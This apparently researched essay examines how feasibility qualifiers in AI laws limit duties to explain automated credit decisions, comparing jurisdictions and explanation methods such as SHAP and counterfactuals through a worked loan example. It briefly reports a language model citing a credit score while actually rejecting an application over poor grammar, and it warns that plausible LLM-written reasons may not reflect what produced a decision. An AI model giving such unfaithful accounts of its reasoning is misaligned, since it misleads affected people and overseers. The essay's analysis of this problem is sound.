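# "Where technically feasible": how feasibility clauses limit the duty to explain AI decisions, and how interpretability research moves the limit

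## What a duty to explain is, and what "technically feasible" adds to it

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell someone how or why an automated system reached a decision. Legislators have attached such duties to decisions on credit, welfare, hiring and other matters where a model's output can change a person's life. Some impose the duty without conditions, while others add a feasibility qualifier, a phrase such as "to the extent technically feasible" that limits the duty to what is possible. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has such a qualifier. Where one applies, how much a bank must explain to a customer it has turned down depends on both the statute and interpretability research, the branch of computer science that tries to find out what inside a model produced a given output.

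The developer builds the system, the deployer uses it to make decisions, and the affected person is whoever the decision is about. A bank that trains its own credit model is both developer and deployer, while one that rents a language model is only the deployer and may know very little about how the model was built.

### One applicant, three refusals

Suppose a woman wants to borrow $8,000. She earns $38,000 a year, has held her job for 14 months and spends 35% of her income on debt repayments. Her credit file also shows a missed payment last spring, but she paid on time and the creditor recorded it incorrectly. She applies to three lenders, and all three refuse her.

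One lender uses a points-based scorecard with a pass mark of 50.

| Item | Her file | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $38,000 | 20 | 30 (from $45,000) |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 5 | 15 (from two years) |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 35% | 10 | 20 (below 30%) |
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 0 | 25 (none) |
| Total | | 35 | 90 |

The table and the pass mark are the whole system, so they show how it works in general. They also show why she failed (35 is less than 50) and what would have changed the result. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 60 and got the loan. Paying down her debts would bring her only to 45, but also staying in her job for another ten months would bring her to 55. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that its calculation is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Rystrøm, Schmitz and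 colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems "glass-box" when their rules come from data and experts can still inspect them. Their example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can look up its coefficients. A regression with thousands of variables can also be inspected, but it is too much for anyone to hold in mind.

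Another lender uses boosted decision trees. The software builds hundreds of small if-then trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that ensembles of this kind now dominate credit benchmarks. Its own credit model combines four sets of trees, 1,650 in all, with a neural network. The lender's model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its calculation directly. The lender could print every tree, and the printout would accurately describe how the system works, but no applicant could use it.

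To say why *this* applicant failed, the lender needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the opaque model has given its output. The usual choice is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. SHAP, the best-known method, does this with a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 22% and hers at 41%. SHAP might divide the 19-point difference into +11 for the missed payment, +7 for the debts, +4 for the short time in the job and −3 for her income. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of her file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results.

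The lender can also offer a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* if those variables had different values and everything else stayed the same. In the paper's example, a loan is refused at an income of £30,000 but would have been granted at £45,000. Here the lender deletes the missed payment and runs the file again, and the risk falls to 29%, under its limit of 36%. The drop is 12 points, where SHAP assigned 11. The two figures can differ because SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, while the counterfactual changes one input and leaves the rest alone.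 One refusal can have many true counterfactuals, and the smallest possible change, which the paper looks for, is not always the most useful one to know, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others.

The last lender gives the whole file (form, bank statements, covering letter) to a large language model and asks for a decision with reasons. The model writes a paragraph about heavy debts and an unreliable payment record, then the word "refuse". This arrangement is less common than the other two, but plausible. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes tests of five language models on funding decisions, using 8,400 financial statement reports. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) gives language models a more limited role in credit, putting another method's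 attributions into words.

Each question is harder to answer for this lender. How the system works in general depends on billions of parameters that the lender did not train. The paragraph appears to tell the applicant why she was refused. But even if the model wrote it before the answer, as a chain of thought, the reasons in it may not have produced the refusal. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model rejected a loan application full of grammatical mistakes and cited the credit score, but approved an application with the same finances in flawless English. The counterfactual is also hard to establish. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that a language model picks each next word partly by a random draw, so the same file can produce different outputs on different runs.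 The lender would have to rerun the file many times with and without the missed payment and compare refusal rates. It would also have to guess which changes to try, and in free text these could include correcting the applicant's spelling.

### What the applicant, and others, need an explanation for

Wachter and her colleagues say an explanation can help an affected person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change for next time. For this applicant, contesting comes first, and her grounds are the false entry in her credit file. She can get the entry corrected without any lender's help, but she has no particular reason to check the file unless someone tells her that a missed payment led to the rejection.

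The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2025 ruling on an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22) that the person needs the explanation so that she can state her view and contest the decision, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that just giving her the algorithm is not enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. A good counterfactual might therefore meet the court's standard, while the printout of 1,650 trees does not.

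The ruling reflects a more general difference, which Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) describe in *Get Your Act Together*. Computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means to something else, usually holding someone accountable. An engineer may therefore be right that a model cannot be made transparent, even though much less would serve the law's purpose.

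A supervisor checking whether a lender refuses one group too often learns little from a single applicant's explanation. The supervisor wants what Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues call global explainability, an account of the model's overall behaviour, while the applicant wants local explainability, an account of the inputs behind one output. Much of what a supervisor wants does not require anyone to understand the model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a deployer can disclose error rates, the system's objectives and the nature of its training data even when the model is thoroughly opaque, and that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. If they are right, a lender that cannot explain why its language model refused an applicant can still feasibly disclose a lot about the system.

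### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly reports what in the model produced the output. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) largely gave the distinction its current form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

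Suppose the language model's paragraph focuses on the applicant's debts, when the missed payment falsely recorded on her file led to the refusal. She spends a year paying the debts down, applies again with the false entry still there, and is refused again. If she had received no explanation, she might have asked more questions after the first refusal.

She could not have caught the problem by reading the paragraph more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A test has to intervene, by removing the input that supposedly decided the matter and checking whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which keeps Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, adds the condition that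 a check must be able to refute the explanation.

The US standards agency NIST separates the same two qualities under other names. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation "meaningful" if its recipient understands it, and says it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. It distinguishes both from the accuracy of the decision. The scorecard's refusal, for example, rests on a payment the applicant never missed. The decision is bad, but the explanation of it is perfectly faithful, which lets her overturn the decision.

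Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it matched that model everywhere, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the opaque one. She adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misreport how it works. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could use race to mimic the predictions fairly well and "explain" them by a factor the first model never used. She recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

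Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation of an opaque model is an approximation and loses information, but conclude instead that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness and work out when a method is faithful enough for a given use. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They also don't accept the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence, because researchers had applied it to attention mechanisms, a component of language models, and later work cast doubt on that claim. They seem right on this point, and it makes the law harder to apply. If faithfulness comes in degrees, so does the feasibility of a faithful explanation, and someone has to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

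### How the qualifier works

A feasibility qualifier ties the legal duty to the research in four steps.

1. The law requires an explanation as far as one is technically feasible.
2. Research determines what is feasible, by producing explanation methods and by showing where they fail.
3. Someone must judge where research stands: the deployer at first, then perhaps a regulator or a court.
4. Developers and deployers choose their models knowing all this.

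The third step needs a feasibility yardstick, a rule specifying whose abilities determine what is feasible, and as of what date. The lender's staff, the developer of the language model and the best laboratory in the world can do very different things with the same model, and all of them can do more each year.

Such a clause would require different things of the three lenders. The lender with the scorecard owes the applicant everything in the table, since producing it takes no extra work and is clearly feasible. The lender with boosted trees can use attribution and counterfactual methods, so it owes her at least some explanation, and the argument will be over whether those methods are faithful enough to count.

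With the language model, the effect of "technically feasible" depends on what kind of explanation has to be feasible, which the phrase does not specify. If a plausible explanation is enough, one is always feasible, because a language model can write fluent reasons for any decision. The qualifier then never excuses anyone, and the applicant gets a paragraph that may lead her to fix the wrong thing. If the explanation must be faithful, the lender can argue that no method produces one for a model of this size. If that argument succeeds, the lender only has to provide generalities, such as the fact that a language model made the decision and the list of documents that went into it, so the applicant would learn least from the lender whose system is hardest to check.

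Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, holds that a right to explanation is feasible only when the model is interpretable, and concludes that lawmakers should confine fully automated decisions to interpretable models. If a statute requires explanations only where technically feasible, the same premise leads to nearly the opposite result. A lender may keep its opaque model, and the applicant loses the right to an explanation. Under an unconditional duty, a lender that couldn't explain its decisions would have to change its model or break the law.

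The qualifier can still be defended. If a law demands the impossible, people may evade it or give up useful systems. Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues report that some financial supervisors have begun to worry that overly strict explainability requirements could impede worthwhile innovation. A qualified duty can also grow without amendment. If researchers learn to produce faithful explanations of language models, the lender that uses a language model will have to explain more than it did before.

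The fourth step calls that defence into question. Cofone and Strandburg stress that decision-makers choose their algorithms and so control how much technical opacity there is. They would not take a claim of opacity at face value, and the loan case supports their view. The lender using a language model says it cannot explain why it refused the applicant, but another lender also refused her and gave its explanation in five lines. Whether an explanation was "feasible" for the first lender depends on whether feasibility is judged only for the model it chose or also for the models it could have chosen.

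## Which laws qualify the duty and which do not

South Korea's Act limits the explanation itself to what is technically feasible. Most of the other laws that apply to an international lender either have no such limit or attach one to something else, such as the information a developer gives its customers or human review of a decision. If the limit applies only to human review, a bank must still explain its decision, though it may not have to offer a review.

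*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) also takes from Jenna Burrell three reasons why an explanation might be missing: a company may keep its system secret to protect intellectual property, the affected person may lack the expertise to follow it, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. Feasibility qualifiers are meant for excess complexity, while trade-secret clauses protect secrecy and plain-language requirements address the lack of expertise. A lender that withholds an explanation to protect its intellectual property is therefore relying on a different clause from one that is unable to explain its system, even if both send the applicant the same uninformative letter.

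### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are not binding, but legislators borrow from them. Under the transparency principle, those who build or run AI systems should provide meaningful information that is "consistent with the state of art". For instance, they should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and enable those harmed by an output to challenge it. Only the part on explanation is qualified further, by the words "where feasible and useful". Under that part, people should get plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic that led to an output, so that they can understand it.

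That condition was added in 2024. Under the 2019 version, people were meant to be able to challenge an outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. The revision moved the factors and the logic to the part about understanding an output, which is qualified. The part about challenging an output still has no qualifier, but it now calls only for information that enables a challenge and doesn't specify what that information is.

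The condition that an explanation be "useful" sensibly excludes a printout of 1,650 decision trees, which is feasible to provide but no use to an applicant. However, a lender could also decide that a rough feature attribution is no use to the applicant, who would probably disagree, and the principle does not specify who judges. It also does not specify whose ability counts. "State of art" suggests the field as a whole, while "feasible" could refer to what one particular company can do.

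### Duties that depend on tools in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not limit explanations to what is technically feasible, but it makes several duties depend on what tools are available. These duties concern high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, and fall mainly on the provider (roughly, the developer).

Article 8(1) requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's technical requirements, taking into account their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". This standard is stricter than a test of the developer's own ability, because a firm can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a method its competitors routinely use. But the standard lags behind research, since a method that one laboratory published last month is unlikely to be "generally acknowledged" yet.

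Under Article 13, the developer must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Read alone, this second duty only requires the developer to describe whatever explanatory features the system has, so a developer whose system has none could write "not applicable". That developer would still have to meet the design duty, and would presumably breach it if no deployer could interpret the system's output.

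Article 14(4)(c) requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "correctly" favours faithful explanations, since a plausible but false one leads the overseer to misread the output. The word "available" makes the duty easier for the developer to meet, at least if it refers to tools the developer has rather than tools that anyone has.

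In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the Act to a real hospital tool that predicts how much longer each intensive-care patient will stay. Coordinators use the predictions to help decide whom to move when beds run out. The team, which included legal experts and engineers, concluded that the Act imposes obligations without concrete technical requirements and focuses on providers and deployers, with little for end-users such as the coordinators. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical detail. If the tool counts as high-risk, Article 13 gives the hospital information and Article 14 gives the coordinator some help, but neither article gives the patient anything.

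So these tool-dependent phrases can limit the affected person's rights only indirectly, because a hospital or bank can't explain to that person what it doesn't understand.

### Article 86 and when it starts

*Article 86* gives the affected person her own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of what the system contributed to the decision, and of the decision's "main elements". The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but the right does not cover it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention feasibility, the state of the art or available tools, and a deployer that only rents its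 model still owes the explanation.

The weak point is the meaning of "main elements". A lender might write that a language model read the file and recommended refusal, and that the main element of the decision was insufficient creditworthiness. That describes the model's role and the decision but doesn't explain why the model recommended refusal. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, quotes a recital under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This counts against the lender's answer, because "insufficient creditworthiness" gives the applicant with the false missed payment on her file no such basis.

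On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The Act's main high-risk duties were to begin then too, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. It moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This postponed Articles 8, 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *Article 113*, which sets out the starting dates, has no separate entry for that chapter. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide that lists eleven changes to the Act, lists none to Article 86.

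Article 86 may in practice cover nobody before December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". "Operators" includes deployers, and the paragraph makes an exception for the Act's prohibitions but none for Article 86. Any system a bank uses today was on the market before December 2027. The Omnibus recitals describe the grace period as being for systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. This wording fits the later Chapter III dates much better than August 2025, when the part on the bodies that certify AI systems began to apply.

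A deployer's second argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, does not apply yet either because it is also in Section 1. An affected person could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which was not postponed. However, Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, so until it applies, nobody can be certain which listed systems count. Together the two arguments make an early claim under Article 86 look weak, even though the Omnibus did not amend that article.

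The grace period also covers some units sold after it ends. If a developer sells one unit of a scoring system in November 2027, later units of the same type and model stay outside the high-risk rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A bank could install that system in 2030 and, on the wording of Article 111(2), still owe no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030. The original Act had a similar grace period with a cut-off in August 2026, so the Omnibus gave developers sixteen more months to market an opaque model under the old rules.

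### Duties with no qualifier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a related right since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to an automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. Article 15(1)(h) has no feasibility clause. Lawyers and scholars long disputed whether it gives people a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them. Dirutigliano and Baldini read the GDPR as mainly a right to information about the process, while AlgoSoc thought the balance had already shifted towards a right to explanation. The Court of Justice took the broader view in its 2025 ruling on an automated credit assessment.

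The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The court widened that category in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to AlgoSoc, an automated score can count as the decision itself if it plays a determining role in what follows. If a loan officer decides an application and treats the score as one consideration among several, the decision still falls outside the GDPR right. Article 86 would cover that decision once it applies. But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it will mainly matter for partly automated decisions and for the rarer ones that involve no personal data.

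The most useful European text for the woman with three refusals is probably the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can demand human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment", covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review. The directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If she lived in the EU, she would therefore have a right to an explanation even if the lender's staff made the final decision. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives gig workers something similar, by including an explanation in their right to have a human review a platform's decision.

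Quebec's Law 25 comes closest to requiring faithful explanations. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing must tell that person, on request, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". Because "led to" is causal, if a missed payment led to a loan refusal, an explanation about the applicant's debts does not meet the requirement, however convincing she finds it. Quebec's legislators may not have had the distinction between faithful and convincing explanations in mind, but their wording fits it better than "meaningful" or "clear" does.

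California's privacy regulator has written comparable rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. On request, a business must explain the logic of its decision-making technology so that consumers can understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them. The business may withhold trade secrets, and the duty applies only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules would help a job applicant more than a consumer whose data federal financial-privacy law already covers, because California's privacy statute exempts much of that data.

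None of these laws makes an exception for a model that nobody can explain.

### Colorado's limit on human review

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that would have required deployers to state the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision and let the affected person appeal to a human "if technically feasible". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced that law before those duties took effect, and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It no longer requires deployers to state the principal reasons, but they must give a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it within thirty days of an adverse outcome. It keeps the right to human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

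Whether a review is commercially reasonable does not directly depend on the state of research. A lender could easily have a person reread every refused application for a $200 loan, but could still argue that the cost makes this commercially unreasonable. Better interpretability methods would not affect that argument unless they also made the review cheaper.

The plain-language description has no such limit, but it doesn't have to contain much. "We refused your application after a language model assessed your file and recommended refusal" describes the decision and the model's role in it. How much more a deployer must write will depend on the state attorney general's rules, which may set standards for describing the technology's role. The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*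 (2026).

The applicant can also request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She gets these only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer", so the limit depends on the deployer's access to the developer's documents. The developer must supply what the deployer reasonably needs and tell the deployer if it withholds anything. Either company may protect trade secrets, but the deployer must tell the consumer when it does so.

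The Colorado act does require the human reviewer to understand why the system produced its output. A review counts as meaningful only if the reviewer has enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", considers the relevant evidence and does not default to the system's answer. The principal factors are easy to identify with a scorecard. If nobody can establish them for a language model's recommendation, the lender can't offer a review that meets the definition. It will then presumably argue that making one possible would be commercially unreasonable, so the limit on review may end up protecting opaque models after all. One obstacle to this argument is the act's provision that using automated technology does not excuse anyone from an obligation under state or federal law. But if the obligation to offer review extends only as far as is commercially reasonable,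 the lender may have no obligation to be excused from.

The applicant could at least have the missed payment corrected, since deployers must give instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data on request. They don't have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so the score the model produced from the false entry can remain until someone runs the file again. To learn the actual reasons for the decision, she would look to federal credit law, and a notice under that law can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets both sets of requirements. She can't sue under the Colorado act because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the company usually gets sixty days to fix the problem first.

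### What the differences change in practice

| Text | Limiting words | What they limit | Whose ability or cost | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Technically feasible | The explanation | Not specified | 22 January 2026 |
| OECD principles | "Where feasible and useful" | Information about what led to an output | Unclear | Not binding; revised 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8, 13 and 14 | State of the art; tools "available" | What developers build and tell deployers | Partly the field's, partly unclear | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
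| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None on feasibility | | | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in effect |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | None on feasibility | | | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | None on feasibility | | | 20 November 2026 |
| Quebec, Law 25 | None on feasibility | | | September 2023 |
| California, privacy rules | None on feasibility | | | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "Commercially reasonable" | Human review | The deployer's costs | 1 January 2027 |

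A lender that can't explain its language model can often avoid the duty to explain by giving the final decision to a loan officer. This is easier than arguing about feasibility, because the lender doesn't have to prove anything about the state of research. It works because the GDPR and Quebec rights apply only to fully automated decisions, and California's only to decisions that are at least close to fully automated. The officer must do more than sign, and in the EU the SCHUFA ruling makes this approach riskier, because a score that officers nearly always follow may itself be the decision. The approach fails under the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers any assessment that involves automated processing.

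The laws also differ on who bears the loss when a developer supplies too little information. In the EU, the deployer bears it. A bank that rents its model must already explain a credit assessment under the Consumer Credit Directive, but the developer's duty to supply interpretable output under Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the bank has to get the information it needs by contract or choose a model it can explain without help. In Colorado, the applicant bears some of the loss, because they can't demand details about the system that the deployer never received.

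Suppose a laboratory published a method that explained a language model's loan refusals faithfully and at a modest price. In South Korea, lenders would eventually owe their customers a fuller explanation than they do today. In Quebec, lenders would still owe the reasons that led to the decision, but could now provide them. In Colorado, an applicant would still receive a description of the model's role, and would gain from the method only if she requested a human review and the lender used the method to inform the reviewer.

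## Whether decisions of scoring and image models can be explained faithfully

A scorecard's decisions can be explained faithfully because adding up its points is the whole calculation. The same is true of other additive models, which pass each input through its own curve and add up the results. The curve for income might flatten out above $60,000, for instance, and the lender could still read off exactly how much an applicant's income contributed. But an additive model can't let one fact change the weight of another, so a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, whatever else is in the file.

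Even with a scorecard, a lender has to pick a comparison before it can name its main reasons. The woman who scored 35 lost 25 points for the missed payment and 10 on each of the other three items. Suppose that people who only just pass typically score 12 for income, 10 for time in their job, 8 for debts and 25 for a clean record. Compared with them, she falls short only on her time in her job and the missed payment. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the official commentary on US credit rules allows a comparison with either people at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. Each comparison gives a true list of reasons, but the lists can differ. The choice hardly matters with a scorecard, because she can see the whole table and make any comparison she likes, but it matters with an opaque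 model because she sees only the list.

### How SHAP divides up a score

The harder problem with opaque models is that their inputs interact. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a short credit history. The missed payment alone would lower her score by 20 points and the short history alone by 10, but together they lower it by 60. The lender refuses anyone whose score falls by more than 30, so it refuses her. It is unclear how many of the 60 points are due to the missed payment, because 30 of them arise only when both factors are present.

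SHAP answers with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is input *j*'s share, *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from other people's files. The second bracket is the change in the output when *j* joins the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. SHAP thus adds the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score from adding each one.

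Two facts can be added to a clean file in only two orders. If the missed payment is added first, it takes off 20 points and the short history then takes off another 40. If the short history is added first, it takes off 10 and the missed payment then takes off another 50. The missed payment's share is the average of 20 and 50, which is 35, and the short history's share is the average of 40 and 10, which is 25. These shares add up to 60. For any model, the formula guarantees that the shares sum to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output.

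The counterfactuals give different figures. Without the missed payment, her score would fall to 10, and without the short history, it would fall to 20. Both are within the limit of 30, so either change alone reverses the refusal. If she reads the SHAP shares as the points that each change would take off her score, she subtracts 25 from 60, gets a score of 35, and wrongly concludes that the lender would have refused her even with a longer credit history.

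The shares are calculated correctly. Thirty of the 60 points arise only when both facts are present, and Shapley's rule splits those 30 equally between the two facts. But very different models can produce the same shares.

| How the facts combine | Missed payment alone | Short history alone | Both | SHAP shares | Without the missed payment | Without the short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
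| They make each other worse | 20 | 10 | 60 | 35 and 25 | Falls by 10: approved | Falls by 20: approved |
| They simply add up | 35 | 25 | 60 | 35 and 25 | Falls by 25: approved | Falls by 35: refused |
| They overlap | 55 | 45 | 60 | 35 and 25 | Falls by 45: refused | Falls by 55: refused |

An applicant who receives the figures 35 and 25 can't tell which of these models refused her, so she doesn't know whether correcting the false missed payment would get her the loan.

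US lenders have to name the principal reasons for a refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley's rule to choose them. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related inputs into factors, divides the gap between the applicant and the profile of an approved customer among them, and names the factors with the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. A late payment adds 3, and frequent credit inquiries add 2.5. The rule splits the 4 units equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a letter with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the entry on credit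 use is an error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The formula also leaves open what it means for an input to be absent. The most common version of SHAP replaces the absent input with values from the whole population, which can produce combinations no real person has, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Another version uses only values from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already fixed. An input that the model never uses can then receive a share because it correlates with one that the model does use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes a proliferation of competing variants.

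### What LIME and counterfactuals claim

The claim behind LIME is more modest than the one behind SHAP. LIME fits its simple formula to the altered copies of the applicant's file and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, so the formula describes roughly how the model behaves near her file. Somebody has to choose how close counts as near, and where the model's output changes sharply between similar files, a different choice can give a different explanation.

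A counterfactual is easier to check. If a lender claims that it would have approved the same file without the missed payment, an auditor with access to the model can test the claim by running that file. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) separates strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it guarantees that the model would refuse every file closer to the applicant's. A weak counterfactual is any file with a different result. Practical software mostly searches near the applicant's file and returns weak counterfactuals, which are true but may miss a smaller change.

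A lender can also mislead an applicant with a true counterfactual. In the worked example, it could tell her that she would have got the loan with a longer credit history. She might then wait three years while the false missed payment stays on her file. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can struggle to detect such selective explanations. The lender has much less choice over what to disclose if it must list every single change that would have reversed the refusal.

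Testing single changes isn't always enough. For the overlapping facts in the table, neither change helps by itself, so the lender has to try both together. This still takes little computation. With 20 inputs and one alternative value for each, a lender can test every single change and every pair in 210 runs. Shapley's formula, applied literally, covers more than a million groups of inputs, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

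### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness delete inputs and measure how the output changes. Two common measures come from a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the tester deletes the inputs an explanation names, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester keeps only those inputs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies both measures to legal texts by masking words.

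These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a credit score falls by 40 points if the file shows a missed payment, a debt in collection, or both, and by another 10 for a short credit history. An applicant has all three, so her score falls by 50. One explanation names the missed payment and the other names the short history. Deleting the missed payment changes nothing, because the debt in collection still triggers the penalty, while deleting the short history raises her score by 10, so the short history is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. The missed payment is better by sufficiency, because it lowers the score by 40 points on its own, while the short history lowers it by only 10.

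Shanklin and colleagues prove that both measures can also conflict with a third, which checks whether attributions predict the effect of small changes. They then rewrite eight tests in a common form to show what each one assumes. They argue that faithfulness is still a coherent idea despite these conflicts. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true, but a list of inputs alone doesn't specify a claim, since it could mean that the decision depended on these inputs or that they were enough to produce it. Once someone specifies which claim is meant, the tests give a definite answer.

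The choice of faithfulness test matters for any law that relies on faithfulness as a standard. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matches explanation methods to the Act's duties by their faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Such a ranking depends on which faithfulness test it uses. A lender that could choose its own test could probably find one that its explanations pass.

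Deletion also produces files unlike any the model was trained on, and the model may behave oddly on them. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2019 with Remove and Retrain, a test that removes the supposedly important inputs and retrains the model without them. But the retrained model is different from the one that refused the applicant.

Testers can also check an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. SHAP recovers each input's actual contribution in additive models, and LIME recovers the weights of a linear model. But these models least need a post hoc explanation.

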